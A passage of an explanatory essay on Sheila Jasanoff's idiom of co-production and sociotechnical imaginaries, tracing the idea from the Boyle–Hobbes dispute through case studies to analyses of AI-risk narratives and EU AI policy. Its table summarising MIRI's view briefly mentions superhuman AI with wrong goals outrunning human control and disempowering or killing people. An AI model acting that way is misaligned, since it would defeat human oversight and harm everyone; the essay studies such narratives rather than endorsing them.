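# Jasanoff's idiom of co-production and its use in AI governance

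## Where the idea came from: science studies before 2004

Co-production is an idea in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make and use science and technology. It holds that scientific knowledge and social order (the arrangement of authority, roles, institutions and norms by which a society runs) form together, so nobody can explain one first and then derive the other from it. The idea grew out of historical and sociological work of the 1980s and 1990s, took its best-known form in 2004, and now appears in research on how governments, companies and experts deal with artificial intelligence.

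The idiom's main author is Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of STS at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. She trained in law and describes herself as a sociologist of knowledge. In 2022 she won the Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, summarized co-production as the idea that how we know and represent the world is inseparable from how we choose to live in it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people decided whether masks stop infection at the same time as they decided whether to wear them, although the first looks like a question for scientists and the second like one for citizens and governments. In an interview for Social Science Bites, *Sheila Jasanoff on Science and Technology Studies* (2022), she reported from a comparison of sixteen countries that only in America had the mask become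 "an article of faith", a sign of being for or against science. So when the official advice changed, Americans argued about the standing of the people who gave it as well as about whether masks worked.

### The trouble with "social construction"

In the 1970s sociologists began to study scientists much as they would study any other group at work. They asked whom researchers believed, how controversies ended, and how one laboratory came to accept another's measurements. They found that getting people to treat a result as a fact takes a good deal of social effort. The usual shorthand was that scientific knowledge is "socially constructed".

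Jasanoff thought the shorthand described the research poorly. Readers took it to mean that society is the cause and knowledge the effect, which careful studies in the field had consistently contradicted. It also discouraged researchers from examining the social half closely. Early studies of scientific controversies, for instance, often explained the outcome by the interests of the groups involved, as if those interests were already fixed. But interests also form over time. No company had an interest in the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide before scientists and governments had made carbon dioxide something to count. Researchers who use "the state", "capital" or "the market" to explain the science likewise tend to stop examining those things themselves.

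Technological determinism is the opposite error, the view that the gene or the computer chip reshapes society according to its own logic and that laws and institutions adapt afterwards. Jasanoff answered that legal and political institutions guide technological change as often as they respond to it, and that people often have the money, skills and habits of thought they use to take up an invention before it exists.

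Some critics of technology had already recognized that machines embody politics. David Noble argued that managers in the machine tool industry adopted numerical control because it let them deskill their workers and keep control of the shop floor. Jasanoff considered this account incomplete because it treated the power of capital as fixed, shaping one machine after another. She contrasted it with a case from William Storey's history of sugar in colonial Mauritius. In the 1920s and 1930s, small planters there did well by growing Uba, a heavy cane with little sucrose, because the factories paid by weight. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for Uba. The planters rioted, and the island's economy came to a standstill. The British government resolved the conflict by supplying new hybrid canes, which yielded so well that planters and factory owners no longer had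 a reason to fight.

To appease the rioters with better plants, the government had to change what grew in the fields, who knew how to grow it, and how the island was taxed. Replacing the old cane also changed the bargain between planters and factories that it had embodied.

By the 1990s the argument over social construction had become a public dispute, the "science wars", in which scientists and their allies accused science studies of treating knowledge as mere politics. *The Politics of the Science Wars*, an essay from the science studies side, lists the charges against those who put science on a level with other kinds of discourse: "unreason, mysticism, anti-Enlightenment, and nihilism". Jasanoff rejected the accusation, but she thought that talk of social construction had made it easy to make. She wanted a vocabulary that would not, even by accident, treat either nature or society as primary.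 That vocabulary ruled out both the scientific defenders' view that knowledge mirrors nature and the more combative sociologists' view that it is a by-product of interests.

### An air pump and a question of trust

Jasanoff found much of what she needed in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, a 1985 book by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer. The book is about a dispute in England in the 1660s between Robert Boyle, a natural philosopher who owned one of the first air pumps, and Thomas Hobbes, who wrote the political treatise *Leviathan*.

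The pump was a glass vessel from which a technician could draw the air. Boyle placed inside it a tube of mercury standing upside down in a basin. As the air left the vessel, the mercury in the tube fell almost to the level of the basin, and Boyle concluded that the weight of the air had been holding it up. He claimed only the "matter of fact", what anyone present could see, and declined to say whether the space above the mercury was a true vacuum.

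Very few people could watch the experiment in person, and the pump was expensive and leaked, so Boyle needed a way to convince people who had not seen the result. He borrowed the use of witnesses from the law courts and had trustworthy gentlemen watch the experiment and attest to it. He cited the Treason Act of 1661, which required two witnesses for a conviction. He also wrote up his experiments in an impersonal style meant to persuade distant readers.

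Hobbes rejected Boyle's whole procedure, for reasons Bruno Latour retells in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1993). Hobbes thought that only a mathematical kind of demonstration could compel everyone to agree, not the testimony of a few chosen men in a closed room. He also had the civil war in mind. He blamed such wars on people who appealed over the sovereign's head to God or to spirits, and now a private club proposed to appeal to nature in the same way. When Hobbes insisted that an invisible ether still filled the emptied vessel, Boyle hung a feather inside to detect the ether's wind. The feather stayed still, which Boyle took as evidence, but Hobbes did not accept that a feather in a jar could decide a question on which the peace of the realm depended.

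So the two men were disagreeing about air and, in the same breath, about whose word a polity should trust. Boyle's answer was a community of experimenters who could disagree about causes while agreeing on facts. Hobbes's answer was a single source of authority. Shapin and Schaffer drew the general lesson in a sentence that Jasanoff quotes: "Solutions to the problem of knowledge are solutions to the problem of social order." They went on to name three ways in which the history of science and the history of politics cover the same ground:

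- Scientists make and maintain a polity of their own, with rules about who may join and whose testimony counts.
- The knowledge they produce inside that polity becomes an element in the politics of the state.
- The character of the scientists' polity and the character of the wider polity depend on each other.

The political theorist Yaron Ezrahi later took up the last of these. According to Jasanoff, he argued that liberal democracies inherited something of Boyle's method: the state acts in full view, and citizens accept its authority because they can watch and judge what it does, rather as Boyle's readers judged his experiments.

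In *Up for Air*, their introduction to a new edition of the book, Shapin and Schaffer (2011) wrote that they could not think of any case of making knowledge to which the principle did not apply. That is a bold claim to rest on a single case study, even one they offered as a pattern for others. Specialists on the period have also disputed parts of the story. Noel Malcolm, who directs the standard edition of Hobbes's works, argued that the book exaggerated how far Hobbes and Boyle disagreed about the evidence for a vacuum. He thinks the Royal Society, the experimenters' own institution, kept Hobbes out because several of its Fellows held political views uncomfortably close to his and wanted to distance themselves from him. If Malcolm is right, the contest between two visions of order was less clear-cut than the book suggests, although concern for political reputation would still have helped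 to decide who could make authoritative claims about nature.

### Nature and society as one result

Latour admired *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* but thought it stopped halfway. Shapin and Schaffer had shown that the "fact" is an invention with a history. Yet they used words such as "power", "interest" and "politics" as if these had no history, even though Hobbes had given them much of their modern meaning. The book ends with the sentence "Hobbes was right." Latour replied that Hobbes was wrong, and that one cannot use his idea of society to explain Boyle's science because both men were inventing their halves of the modern world at the same time.

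A dispute about method lay behind this. The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor had asked his colleagues to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, where earlier sociologists had explained only the false ones. Latour accepted the rule but pointed out that all of Bloor's causes were social. He proposed a wider rule, which he took from his colleague Michel Callon: a researcher may not use nature to explain society or society to explain nature, because both need explaining. He wrote that society is no less constructed than nature, and that both result from "one single stabilization process".

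The pump illustrates this process. It begins as a mixture of mercury, glass, leaking gaskets, a technician, some gentlemen and a royal charter. Other experimenters across Europe then build pumps, and an expensive, unreliable machine gradually becomes cheap standard equipment. Boyle's account of the air spreads at the same rate as the machines and the people who can work them. Once all this has settled, people assign air pressure to nature and the community of experimenters to society, as if the first had been established without a pump and the second had formed without mercury. Latour calls the mixing "mediation" and the sorting "purification", and he argues that the moderns have always done both while admitting only to purification. Towards the end of the book he speaks of "the co-production of sciences and societies", and Jasanoff credits him with formally introducing the term.

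Jasanoff adopted the principle and shared Latour's criticism of Shapin and Schaffer, who in her view largely took the political order of Restoration England for granted. But she found Latour's own account incomplete. He describes the world as networks that tie people and things together. In his account, a network is powerful mainly because it is large, and memory, belief and ideology hardly figure. Jasanoff asked, "Who loses and who wins through the constitution of networks?" and found little in his work that would answer the question. She also found no explanation of why people in one country believe a scientific claim that people in another doubt, or why some networks stay in dispute for decades while others settle quickly.

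James Scott's research on state planning gave Jasanoff some evidence that size alone does not bring power. Scott studied collective farming in Russia, the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania and the building of Brasília. In each case planners imposed standard units on enormous numbers of people, which according to Latour's account should have made the planners very powerful. Most of these schemes still failed, because people worked around them. In Brasília, an unplanned city grew up beside the planned one to house the construction workers, for whom the planners had made no room.

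Latour could reply that "winners", "losers" and "cultures" are the kind of ready-made social categories he had warned against, and that a researcher who starts from them risks treating society as a cause again. Jasanoff holds that these categories also have histories, but that researchers should still ask who gains. Doing both at once is difficult. *States of Knowledge* was her attempt, and it looks for co-production in the making of identities, institutions, discourses and representations.

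### Two other meanings of the word

Most search results for "co-production" use the term in a different sense from Jasanoff's. In public administration, it goes back to the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, who used it from the 1970s for services that citizens help to deliver. For example, the police rely on residents to report crimes, and schools rely on pupils to do their work. This sense of the term concerns who contributes to a service, not scientific knowledge.

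In research policy, co-production usually means that scientists work with the people who will use or be affected by their results, in the hope that the results will be better and more widely accepted. Jasanoff distinguished her own meaning from this one in a 2014 interview, Future Earth's *To be inclusive, you need more voices*. She jokingly called the policy version "Miramax co-production", after the film credits in which everyone who contributed gets a line. She didn't object to it as a way of bringing more voices into research, but her own co-production is "something that is going on in the world ...", rather than a strategy for getting a sound result.

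Jasanoff's example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments assess climate science. In her account, governments used it to turn climate into a single global object, in which a molecule of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever it comes from. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, writing in New Delhi, objected that this way of counting treated emissions from a subsistence farmer's rice paddy the same as those from a rich household's third car. They proposed distinguishing "subsistence" from "luxury" emissions. Future Earth quotes Jasanoff's comment that the two were "naive co-productionists", since they had attached a moral word to a physical quantity. Counting all molecules alike is correct as physics, but using that count to divide up the duty to cut emissions involves a judgement about fairness.

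The distinction matters when reading about AI because many papers on the "co-production" of AI systems mean participation, in which patients, workers or residents help to design or assess a system. An author who recommends co-production probably means participation, which can be done badly or left out. Co-production in Jasanoff's sense happens regardless, even when a company consults no outsiders and decides privately what will count as a dangerous model.

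## The 2004 statement: knowledge and social order made together

Jasanoff wrote the first two chapters and the afterword of *States of Knowledge*. The eleven chapters in between are case studies by other scholars, on subjects from seventeenth-century experimenters to genome laboratories. In her chapters, Jasanoff sets out what the cases have in common.

Jasanoff describes co-production as symmetrical. Researchers have to look for the social commitments in scientific claims and for the knowledge and physical equipment that sustain social institutions. For example, only a state with officials and some authority can count a whole population, and the census in turn helps the state govern. The political scientist Benedict Anderson, on whom Jasanoff draws, argued that censuses, maps and newspapers also taught people to think of themselves as a nation.

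Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom rather than a theory, because calling it a theory would mean claiming "lawlike consistency and predictive power" for it. The idiom is a way of interpreting cases that keeps researchers from leaving out either knowledge or social order. They ask the same questions of each case but have no law from which to derive the answers. Jasanoff still expects the idiom to help them describe, explain and judge events, and even, within limits, predict them. People usually want theories for explanation and prediction, so most objections to her approach concern these two.

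### Two strands and four questions

Jasanoff sorts earlier research into two strands. One is constitutive co-production, for which Latour is her starting point. It concerns how new objects come into being and how people decide whether those objects belong to nature or to society. When researchers near Edinburgh announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, presidents and prime ministers reacted within days. Yet Dolly lived out her life as an ordinary farm animal, although she was a deliberate genetic copy of another creature. Jasanoff thinks these early classifications deserve the closest attention, because once an arrangement looks natural it is hard to recover what people disagreed about.

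Interactional co-production starts from a world where people already know, for practical purposes, what counts as science and what as politics. It concerns how the two adjust to each other during a conflict, as in Shapin and Schaffer's history of the air pump. In the afterword, Jasanoff concedes that the strands overlap, because what people find depends partly on earlier choices about how to look.

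Four questions recur in this research. The first belongs to the constitutive strand and the others to the interactional one:

- How do people come to recognize, name and measure a new object?
- How does a controversy end, with one set of ideas displacing another?
- How does knowledge made in one place become usable elsewhere, for instance when a laboratory result goes before a court?
- Why does supposedly universal science take on local habits in different countries?

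### Four ordering instruments

Jasanoff argues that co-production mostly follows four pathways, which she calls ordering instruments: making identities, institutions, discourses and representations.

An identity is who or what someone is recognized to be, such as an expert, a patient or a European. People often redefine identities when new knowledge upsets an old arrangement. Vololona Rabeharisoa and Michel Callon studied a French association of muscular dystrophy patients whose members gathered data on the disease and negotiated the details of research with specialists. The members became partners in the research as well as its subjects.

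Charis Thompson follows a collective identity through the history of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. CITES bans commercial trade in species listed in Appendix I and allows regulated trade in those in Appendix II. In 1989 its members voted 76 to 11 to put the African elephant in Appendix I, which stopped the legal ivory trade. Many East African conservationists supported the ban because poachers were destroying their herds. Several southern African governments opposed it. They thought they had more elephants than the land could support, and they wanted to sell ivory to pay for conservation.

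Counting elephants had not settled the dispute. In 1977 the zoologist Iain Douglas-Hamilton surveyed Africa's elephants by questionnaire, and the replies ranged from proper counts to guesses. His main opponent, Ian Parker, attacked the survey as bad science, but Parker's own models were based on the closely managed reserves typical of the south. Later counts were much better, but the two regions still disagreed because they had different herds and different ideas about how to look after them.

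In 1997, two days before a CITES conference in Harare, delegations from the 37 African states with wild elephants agreed on a common position. The herds of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe could move to Appendix II if there was independent monitoring, a way to restore the ban quickly, and a delay of 21 months before any trade. The conference accepted this. Elephants in those three countries were now "manageable", while elephants elsewhere remained "endangered". Thompson argues that the compromise depended on Africans speaking as Africans, the people who live with elephants and bear the burden, against Western animal rights groups that wanted one rule for the whole species.

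Jasanoff goes a little far when she summarizes the case by denying that the new status came from a scientific finding about elephant biology. Thompson reports that an expert panel had been satisfied with the state of the southern herds since 1992, and that southern governments were threatening to trade outside the treaty. The herds' condition and this threat must have had some effect. The shared identity better explains the form of the settlement, in which one species has two legal statuses.

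A representation is a picture, count, map or model that people accept as standing for part of the world. Clark Miller's example is the climate. For most of the twentieth century, meteorologists treated a place's climate as its average weather over a long time. A 1966 report from the US National Academy of Sciences accepted that carbon dioxide might warm the air by a few degrees, and compared this with past changes that had done local damage without stopping "the steady advance of civilization". By the 1980s, researchers were using computer models to represent the air, oceans, ice and vegetation as a single system.

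The expected warming had not grown in the meantime. The IPCC's later estimate, 1.5 to 4.5 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, was similar. But scientists now described warming as a risk to the whole planet, and so as a matter for a world body. This change was probably not enough by itself. The UN Environment Programme also wanted to repeat the success of the 1987 ozone treaty, which governments had just concluded.

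In Jasanoff's account, institutions store a society's tested ways of deciding what is true and what to do about it. At the IPCC's first meeting, in November 1988, nobody was sure what kind of institution it was. The United States sent more than twenty people led by a State Department official, while Germany sent one academic, who quickly asked the embassy in Geneva for a diplomat. The panel put climate science in one working group, with extensive peer review, and impacts and policy responses in two others.

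That division left open who should take part. If the panel was purely scientific, poorer countries needed to send only specialists with knowledge others lacked. Their governments replied that poverty and access to technology were part of the problem, and in 1990 they voted for a separate UN body to negotiate the climate treaty. Miller argues that it was hard to separate the debate over what climate change was from the debate over who should govern it.

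A discourse is a shared way of speaking that often carries assumptions. Michael Lynch read transcripts of American and English trials that turned on DNA evidence. A lawyer who calls an expert usually begins by going through the witness's CV, and the opposing lawyer then looks for the limits of that expertise. Some disputes were over whether practical laboratory experience or statistical analysis should carry more weight. By the end, the court has decided both whether the witness is an expert and what counts as an expert for the purposes of the trial.

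### Uba cane and the economic explanation

The dispute over Uba cane in Mauritius is Jasanoff's neatest example, but also the one most open to a purely economic explanation. Uba was a poor bargain for anyone paying by weight, but the factories accepted it until the depression of the 1930s pushed sugar prices down. The price cut of 1937 threatened the small planters' income, so they rioted, and the government supplied better canes because it wanted order and a working sugar industry. Every step follows from somebody's interest, and the fall in sugar prices explains the timing.

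Other accounts of that year further support the economic explanation. *Overlapping Ideologies and Class Formation in Mauritius, 1937–38* (2017), a conference paper, describes a strike in August 1937 in which four men died in a clash between estate managers and casual workers, and attributes the workers' discontent to low wages. A retrospective in the Mauritius Times mentions protests by small planters and workers that month, followed by a march by labourers to confront an estate owner who had refused them a pay increase. Better cane could settle a dispute over cane prices, but it did not directly help labourers who had no cane to sell. Jasanoff's short version, in which new plants resolve the crisis, therefore explains only part of the unrest.

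Co-production mainly adds to the account of the settlement. Besides supplying the canes, the government set up a Central Board to arbitrate between planters and factories. The board stopped millers from making unlawful deductions, but its chemical analysis also showed that the small planters' canes contained less sucrose, which strengthened the case for paying them less. Jasanoff puts this in an endnote, though it may be her best evidence. Under the old bargain, a planter needed only a scale to know what a load was worth. Under the board, the value also depended on a chemist's analysis, and planters relied on the government for their plants and for much of the knowledge of how to grow them.

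An economic historian could explain the board in terms of interests, as a way to reduce disputes over quality. But a test had changed what the planters had to care about, so their interests were no longer quite the same. The economic account therefore explains the riot at least as well as Jasanoff's, while hers explains more about the order that followed.

### One test in two countries

A single case can't show what would have happened under a different social order. John Carson's chapter on intelligence testing comes closer because it examines the use of the same instrument in two countries.

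The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their first scale in 1905, after Binet joined a government commission on children who were falling behind at school. By 1911 they were recommending it for many other uses, including choosing careers. Few people in France followed this recommendation. Psychologists used the scale as one technique among several, mainly for children with suspected disabilities and for young offenders. A national survey of children's intellectual level, proposed in the 1930s, did not produce its report until 1954.

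The psychologist Henry Goddard brought the scale to the United States in 1908. Lewis Terman revised it in 1916, using nearly 1,000 Californian schoolchildren to set the norms, and adopted the intelligence quotient (IQ), which reduces a person's result to one number. During the First World War psychologists tested more than 1.75 million soldiers and reported that the average recruit had a mental age of thirteen. A public argument followed over whether democracy could survive if this were true. By the mid-1920s schools, universities and employers were regularly using the tests to help sort people.

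Carson explains the difference by how each country reconciled equality with the selection of an elite. France had a national school system with competitive examinations, in principle open to everyone, and its graduates ran the state, so officials saw no need for a second measure of merit. American schooling was local and uneven, and many Americans distrusted the idea of a central government training and choosing the elite. Giving everybody the same test, said to measure a natural quality, offered a way to rank people without giving the state that job.

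This is an example of co-production because culture influenced whether people used the test, and the test's spread also changed the argument about merit. American psychologists rebuilt the test for mass use, first for army groups and then as a multiple-choice product that companies sold. Even critics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, who attacked the claims made for the army results, accepted that intelligence mattered and that tests had some uses.

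Two countries are still a small sample, and they differed in other ways that Carson records. Binet died in 1911, and his laboratory went to a younger rival instead of to Simon. French psychologists preferred clinical and laboratory work to practical applications. The US Army needed to sort an enormous number of men quickly. Any of these could account for some of the gap. But they don't easily explain why Americans, unlike the French, argued about the tests as a question of democracy, and Carson's explanation is most persuasive on this point.

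### Objections and replies

Jasanoff herself raises the most obvious worry about co-production by quoting a children's song: "Everything hangs together because it's all one piece." If co-production means only that science and society are connected, nobody would deny it or learn anything from it. She replies that the connections run along particular pathways, which researchers can trace. This only partly answers the worry, because she also says that identities, institutions, discourses and representations are basic to all current social thought, and a list that broad excludes very little. The case studies provide a better reply because their claims are specific. Miller, for example, claims that climate became a subject for world government only after scientists began to represent it as one system.

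Jasanoff writes that co-production "begs for illustration rather than proof," but her contributors chose their own cases and already shared the approach, so their eleven successes are weak evidence that it works in general. No result could refute an idiom, though a particular account written in it can be wrong. Miller's account, for example, would fail if governments had built a world climate body while scientists still thought of climate as local weather.

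Jasanoff does this kind of checking in one of her notes. James Scott had reported that nine-year-olds living in Brasília's apartment blocks all drew a detached house with a pitched roof when asked to draw "home". He took this as a sign that they resisted the planned city. Jasanoff recalls drawing the same house as a child in Calcutta, where such roofs are virtually unknown. She suspects the picture came from Western children's books and films. Her alternative shows that evidence can count against an interpretation, though it doesn't settle the matter.

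Social scientists looking for causes may find the approach frustrating. Miller writes that co-productionist accounts typically have no "independent causal prime mover", and Jasanoff says that they make simple "why" questions harder to answer and open up "how" questions instead. She compares this to biology after genetics, where Richard Lewontin argued that genes, organisms and environments all act on one another, so an account based on genes alone is inadequate. This is a fair defence of complicated explanations, but researchers still need to say which influences mattered more. A government deciding whether to copy the Mauritian settlement, for example, would want to know whether the canes or the recovery of prices had calmed the island. Carson's comparison goes some way towards answering that kind of question, but most of the single-case chapters do not.

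Critics still accused Jasanoff of reducing science to politics after the science wars ended. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, lists her among scholars of science who have gone badly wrong, and accuses her of supporting "lawyers' dominance above scientists' evidence". The 2004 book gives the charge little support. In it, Jasanoff denies that science is a by-product of social and political interests, and she accepts that it has a special standing in modern culture. But she argues that people had to earn that standing, in laboratories, courts and government offices.

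Co-production gives researchers no method for deciding which side in a scientific dispute has the better evidence, and this milder version of the complaint is harder to answer. Carson can explain why Americans cared so much about a mental age of thirteen, but experts in testing would have to judge whether the army tests measured intelligence.

Jasanoff is cautious about prediction. She calls it "the hardest case" and wonders why any social science claims to foresee the future. She claims that co-production is predictive in roughly the way good history is. It can reveal habits that a society is likely to fall back on, but not what will happen next year. Carson opens his chapter with an example. In 2001 the president of the University of California proposed to stop requiring the SAT, a college admission test, because he thought such tests did not fit American ideas about merit and who should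 get opportunities. A reader who knew the quarrels of the 1920s would have recognized the argument, but could not have used them to predict when it would return or who would win.

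## Sociotechnical imaginaries, from nuclear power to visions of AI risk

Carson's comparison of intelligence testing in France and the United States suggested that two countries can take up the same science in different ways. Jasanoff's next book, *Designs on Nature* (2005), makes the same kind of comparison for biotechnology in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union. American and European regulators had much the same studies of genetically modified crops, but American farmers were soon planting the crops on a large scale, while European governments stopped approving new ones for several years.

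Jasanoff explains such differences through civic epistemology, her term for the habits by which a country's public tests knowledge claims used in collective decisions. In her account, Americans tend to trust a claim once rival experts have attacked it in the open, often in court. The British put more trust in experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans in committees where the main institutions and interests are all represented. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Jasanoff describes these habits as expectations about how the state should produce, test and use knowledge. According to the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, she told a seminar that it was "no longer enough to think about power in a top-down manner", because the people over whom officials exercise power are part of how that power works.

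Sudall cites Christopher Hamlin's review of *Designs on Nature* to object that scholars of science welcome causes labelled social and neglect material ones. The objection has some merit. The United States exported far more maize and soya than Europe did, and Britain had just had the mad cow disease scandal, in which ministers had assured the public that beef was safe. Trade and a food scare could explain much of the gap. But the scare did its damage partly by destroying trust in official experts, and such trust is a central concern of civic epistemology.

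### Two ways to imagine the atom

Civic epistemology concerns how people judge claims about the world as it is. Governments also spend heavily on things that do not exist yet, for which there is little to test. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling planned to study this by comparing the United States, South Korea and Germany. Their project proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, introduced sociotechnical imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and social order" centred on innovative science and technology.

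*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Leaders in both countries had long linked the atom to nationhood, but in different ways. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so needed "containment", which is also the engineering term for the shell around a reactor. In South Korea, the dominant idea was "atoms for development". The state imported nuclear technology and built it into its own scientific and political institutions.

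Jasanoff and Kim argue that these imaginaries lay behind very different responses to the same shocks: the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. South Korea kept building reactors throughout. Fuel and money must also have mattered. American utilities had plenty of coal and were already cancelling reactors before 1979 because costs were rising, while South Korea imported nearly all its fuel. But dependence on imported fuel can't be the whole explanation, because Italy also imported most of its fuel yet closed its reactors after Chernobyl.

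"Atoms for development" was the state's vision, and it's unclear how many South Koreans shared it. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* compares how nuclear experts, environmental campaigners and local residents talked about a plan to put a nuclear waste repository in Buan, a rural town in southwestern South Korea, between 2003 and 2005. The residents had their own ideas of a good future for the area, but these had little influence on nuclear policy.

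### From nations to companies and movements

Jasanoff revised the concept in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a volume she edited with Kim. She redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed" visions of desirable futures attainable through science and technology. One engineer's forecast doesn't qualify because it isn't collectively held. A popular film about robots may spread a vision widely, but the vision isn't institutionally stabilised until laws, budgets or careers depend on it. People must also perform the vision in public, for instance in speeches, product demonstrations and national strategies.

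The 2009 version of the concept was about nations. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) explain in *Shaping the future* that the 2015 version also allows corporations, social movements and professional societies to hold an imaginary, and that several imaginaries can compete within one society. This broader version covers cases like Buan and allows researchers to apply the concept to AI companies.

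Jasanoff's idiom of co-production holds that people make knowledge and social order together. Her later concept of sociotechnical imaginaries adds that they do so with a particular future in mind. For example, a government that expects nuclear power to make the country rich trains engineers and builds plants. The engineers and plants then make that future easier to believe in and more expensive to abandon.

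Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary. It originates with a few people, becomes embedded in institutions, meets resistance, and extends to new places. Many visions never get that far. Stephen Hilgartner calls a vision held only by a small elite a "vanguard vision". Hendriks and colleagues cite Swedish plans to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, which technical experts and some policymakers support but which resonate little with the public. Visions also change as they spread to new places. Britain, Portugal and Singapore set out to copy the way the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turns research into business. Britain confined the experiment to Cambridge University, Portugal built a national network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore used the model to form alliances abroad.

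By December 2021, the two founding works had 1,823 citing publications. Hendriks and colleagues read 306 articles that made real use of the concept, spread over 150 journals, and they have several complaints:

- Some authors apply the concept over and over without developing it, and so risk cutting it off from the theory behind it.
- Terms such as "technovisions" and "sociotechnical visions" multiply, and it's unclear whether they refer to different things.
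- Fewer than ten of the articles study historical imaginaries, although the concept is supposed to explain why some visions last.
- Researchers often show that faith in technological solutions is dominant, but seldom explain why it persists.
- The field needs more discussion of its methods.

The complaint about persistence seems the most serious. A patient reader can find a vision of the future in almost any policy document, so finding one explains little unless the researcher also shows what effect it had.

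### Visions of AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three camps in the argument over AI risk, using one text for each. For those who fear that AI could end humanity, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that studies this danger. For the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. For critics of present harms such as racial bias and exploited labour, they chose the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. They asked the same questions of each text on four dimensions:

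| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision of the future** | Superhuman AI with the wrong goals disempowers or kills everyone | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may also refuse it |
| **Social order and values** | Safety comes first, but AI labs do not take the danger seriously | Markets and "builders" benefit everyone, and regulators get in the way | Communities help to design research and receive payment for it |
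| **Role of science and technology** | AI takes over research and outruns human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and sometimes it is better not to build |
| **Room for human choice** | States can still agree on an "off switch", if they act soon | Entrepreneurs bring progress if governments leave them free | Grassroots movements can change a course that now favours elites |

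Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They recommend a pragmatic approach in which governments record the harms that AI actually causes, test policies on a small scale and revise them.

The comparison is useful, but the charge of determinism is too broad. A doctor who warns that an infection will spread without treatment isn't a determinist. MIRI and DAIR both make warnings of this kind, and DAIR expressly says that people can refuse a technology. One text per camp is also thin evidence of what that camp believes. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in the policies of several governments, but they acknowledge that they have not traced how the ideas reached those policies.

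The vision of an AI race seems to cross borders. In 40 interviews with people who work on or write about AI in Germany, the United States and China, it came up in all three countries, usually along with a fear of falling behind, but its meaning varied. Germans spoke of Europe keeping its independence through good regulation, and Americans of staying dominant. Chinese interviewees described a would-be superpower held back by a shortage of chips and a taste for quick profits. Many Germans and Americans, especially academics and people from NGOs, preferred to call AI a tool for which humans are responsible, while Chinese interviewees more often presented it as a trustworthy answer to social problems. Some of that last difference may come from the sample, which included no Chinese journalists or NGO staff.

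Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, turns to companies. He closely reads two essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do: *The Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published in September 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the following month. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten times that. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

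- Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei objects to leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to foresee a doubled human lifespan.
- Each presents AGI as the next step in history. Altman sums up decades of research, investment and rivalry in the words "deep learning worked".
- Each concedes some risks, but the concessions do not change the optimistic conclusion.
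- Neither essay discusses competitors or revenue, yet the future it describes depends on companies like the author's own.

Barkett thinks two rivals with different attitudes to risk would have reason to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from the position their companies occupy. Following Jasanoff's point that interests also have a history, Barkett argues that the essays help to create the role from which the two men speak, that of steward of humanity's technological future. A cynic would say the essays only serve to reassure investors and regulators.

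Two essays are limited evidence for a collectively held imaginary. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so he and Altman may have drawn on the same ideas. Barkett does not compare their essays with one from a company in a different position, or study how readers reacted. He therefore treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, which makes "vanguard vision" the better term. He also credits the 2015 definition to the 2009 article, a small example of the loose use that Hendriks and colleagues criticise. The misattribution matters here because the 2009 article was about nations.

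Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, make a similar slip about the definition. They compare three European Union documents: the 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group, the binding AI Act of 2024, and the voluntary 2025 code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. They use eight dimensions, including the future each document promises, the risks it names and the people it holds responsible. The guidelines treated ethics as a continuing public discussion and included social and environmental well-being. The code makes trust a matter of paperwork, with companies writing their own safety frameworks, setting criteria for acceptable risk and filing reports on their models. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU treats AI as a technical problem with technical solutions and lets the largest companies help to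 regulate themselves.

Oleart and Flores Moleón's best evidence is the contrast between the guidelines and the code. But their article is openly polemical (they call the phrase "human-centric" AI "political bullshit"), and they overstate their case in places. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, yet they write that it does not acknowledge the direct material consequences of developing AI. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Brussels merely reproduces Silicon Valley's outlook.

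### Does a vision make a risk speculative?

Oldenburg and Papyshev repeatedly call existential risk "speculative". They spend many pages on how MIRI tells its story and very few on whether its premises are true, so a reader could easily conclude, though they do not say so, that the risk is speculative because MIRI presents it as part of a vision of the future.

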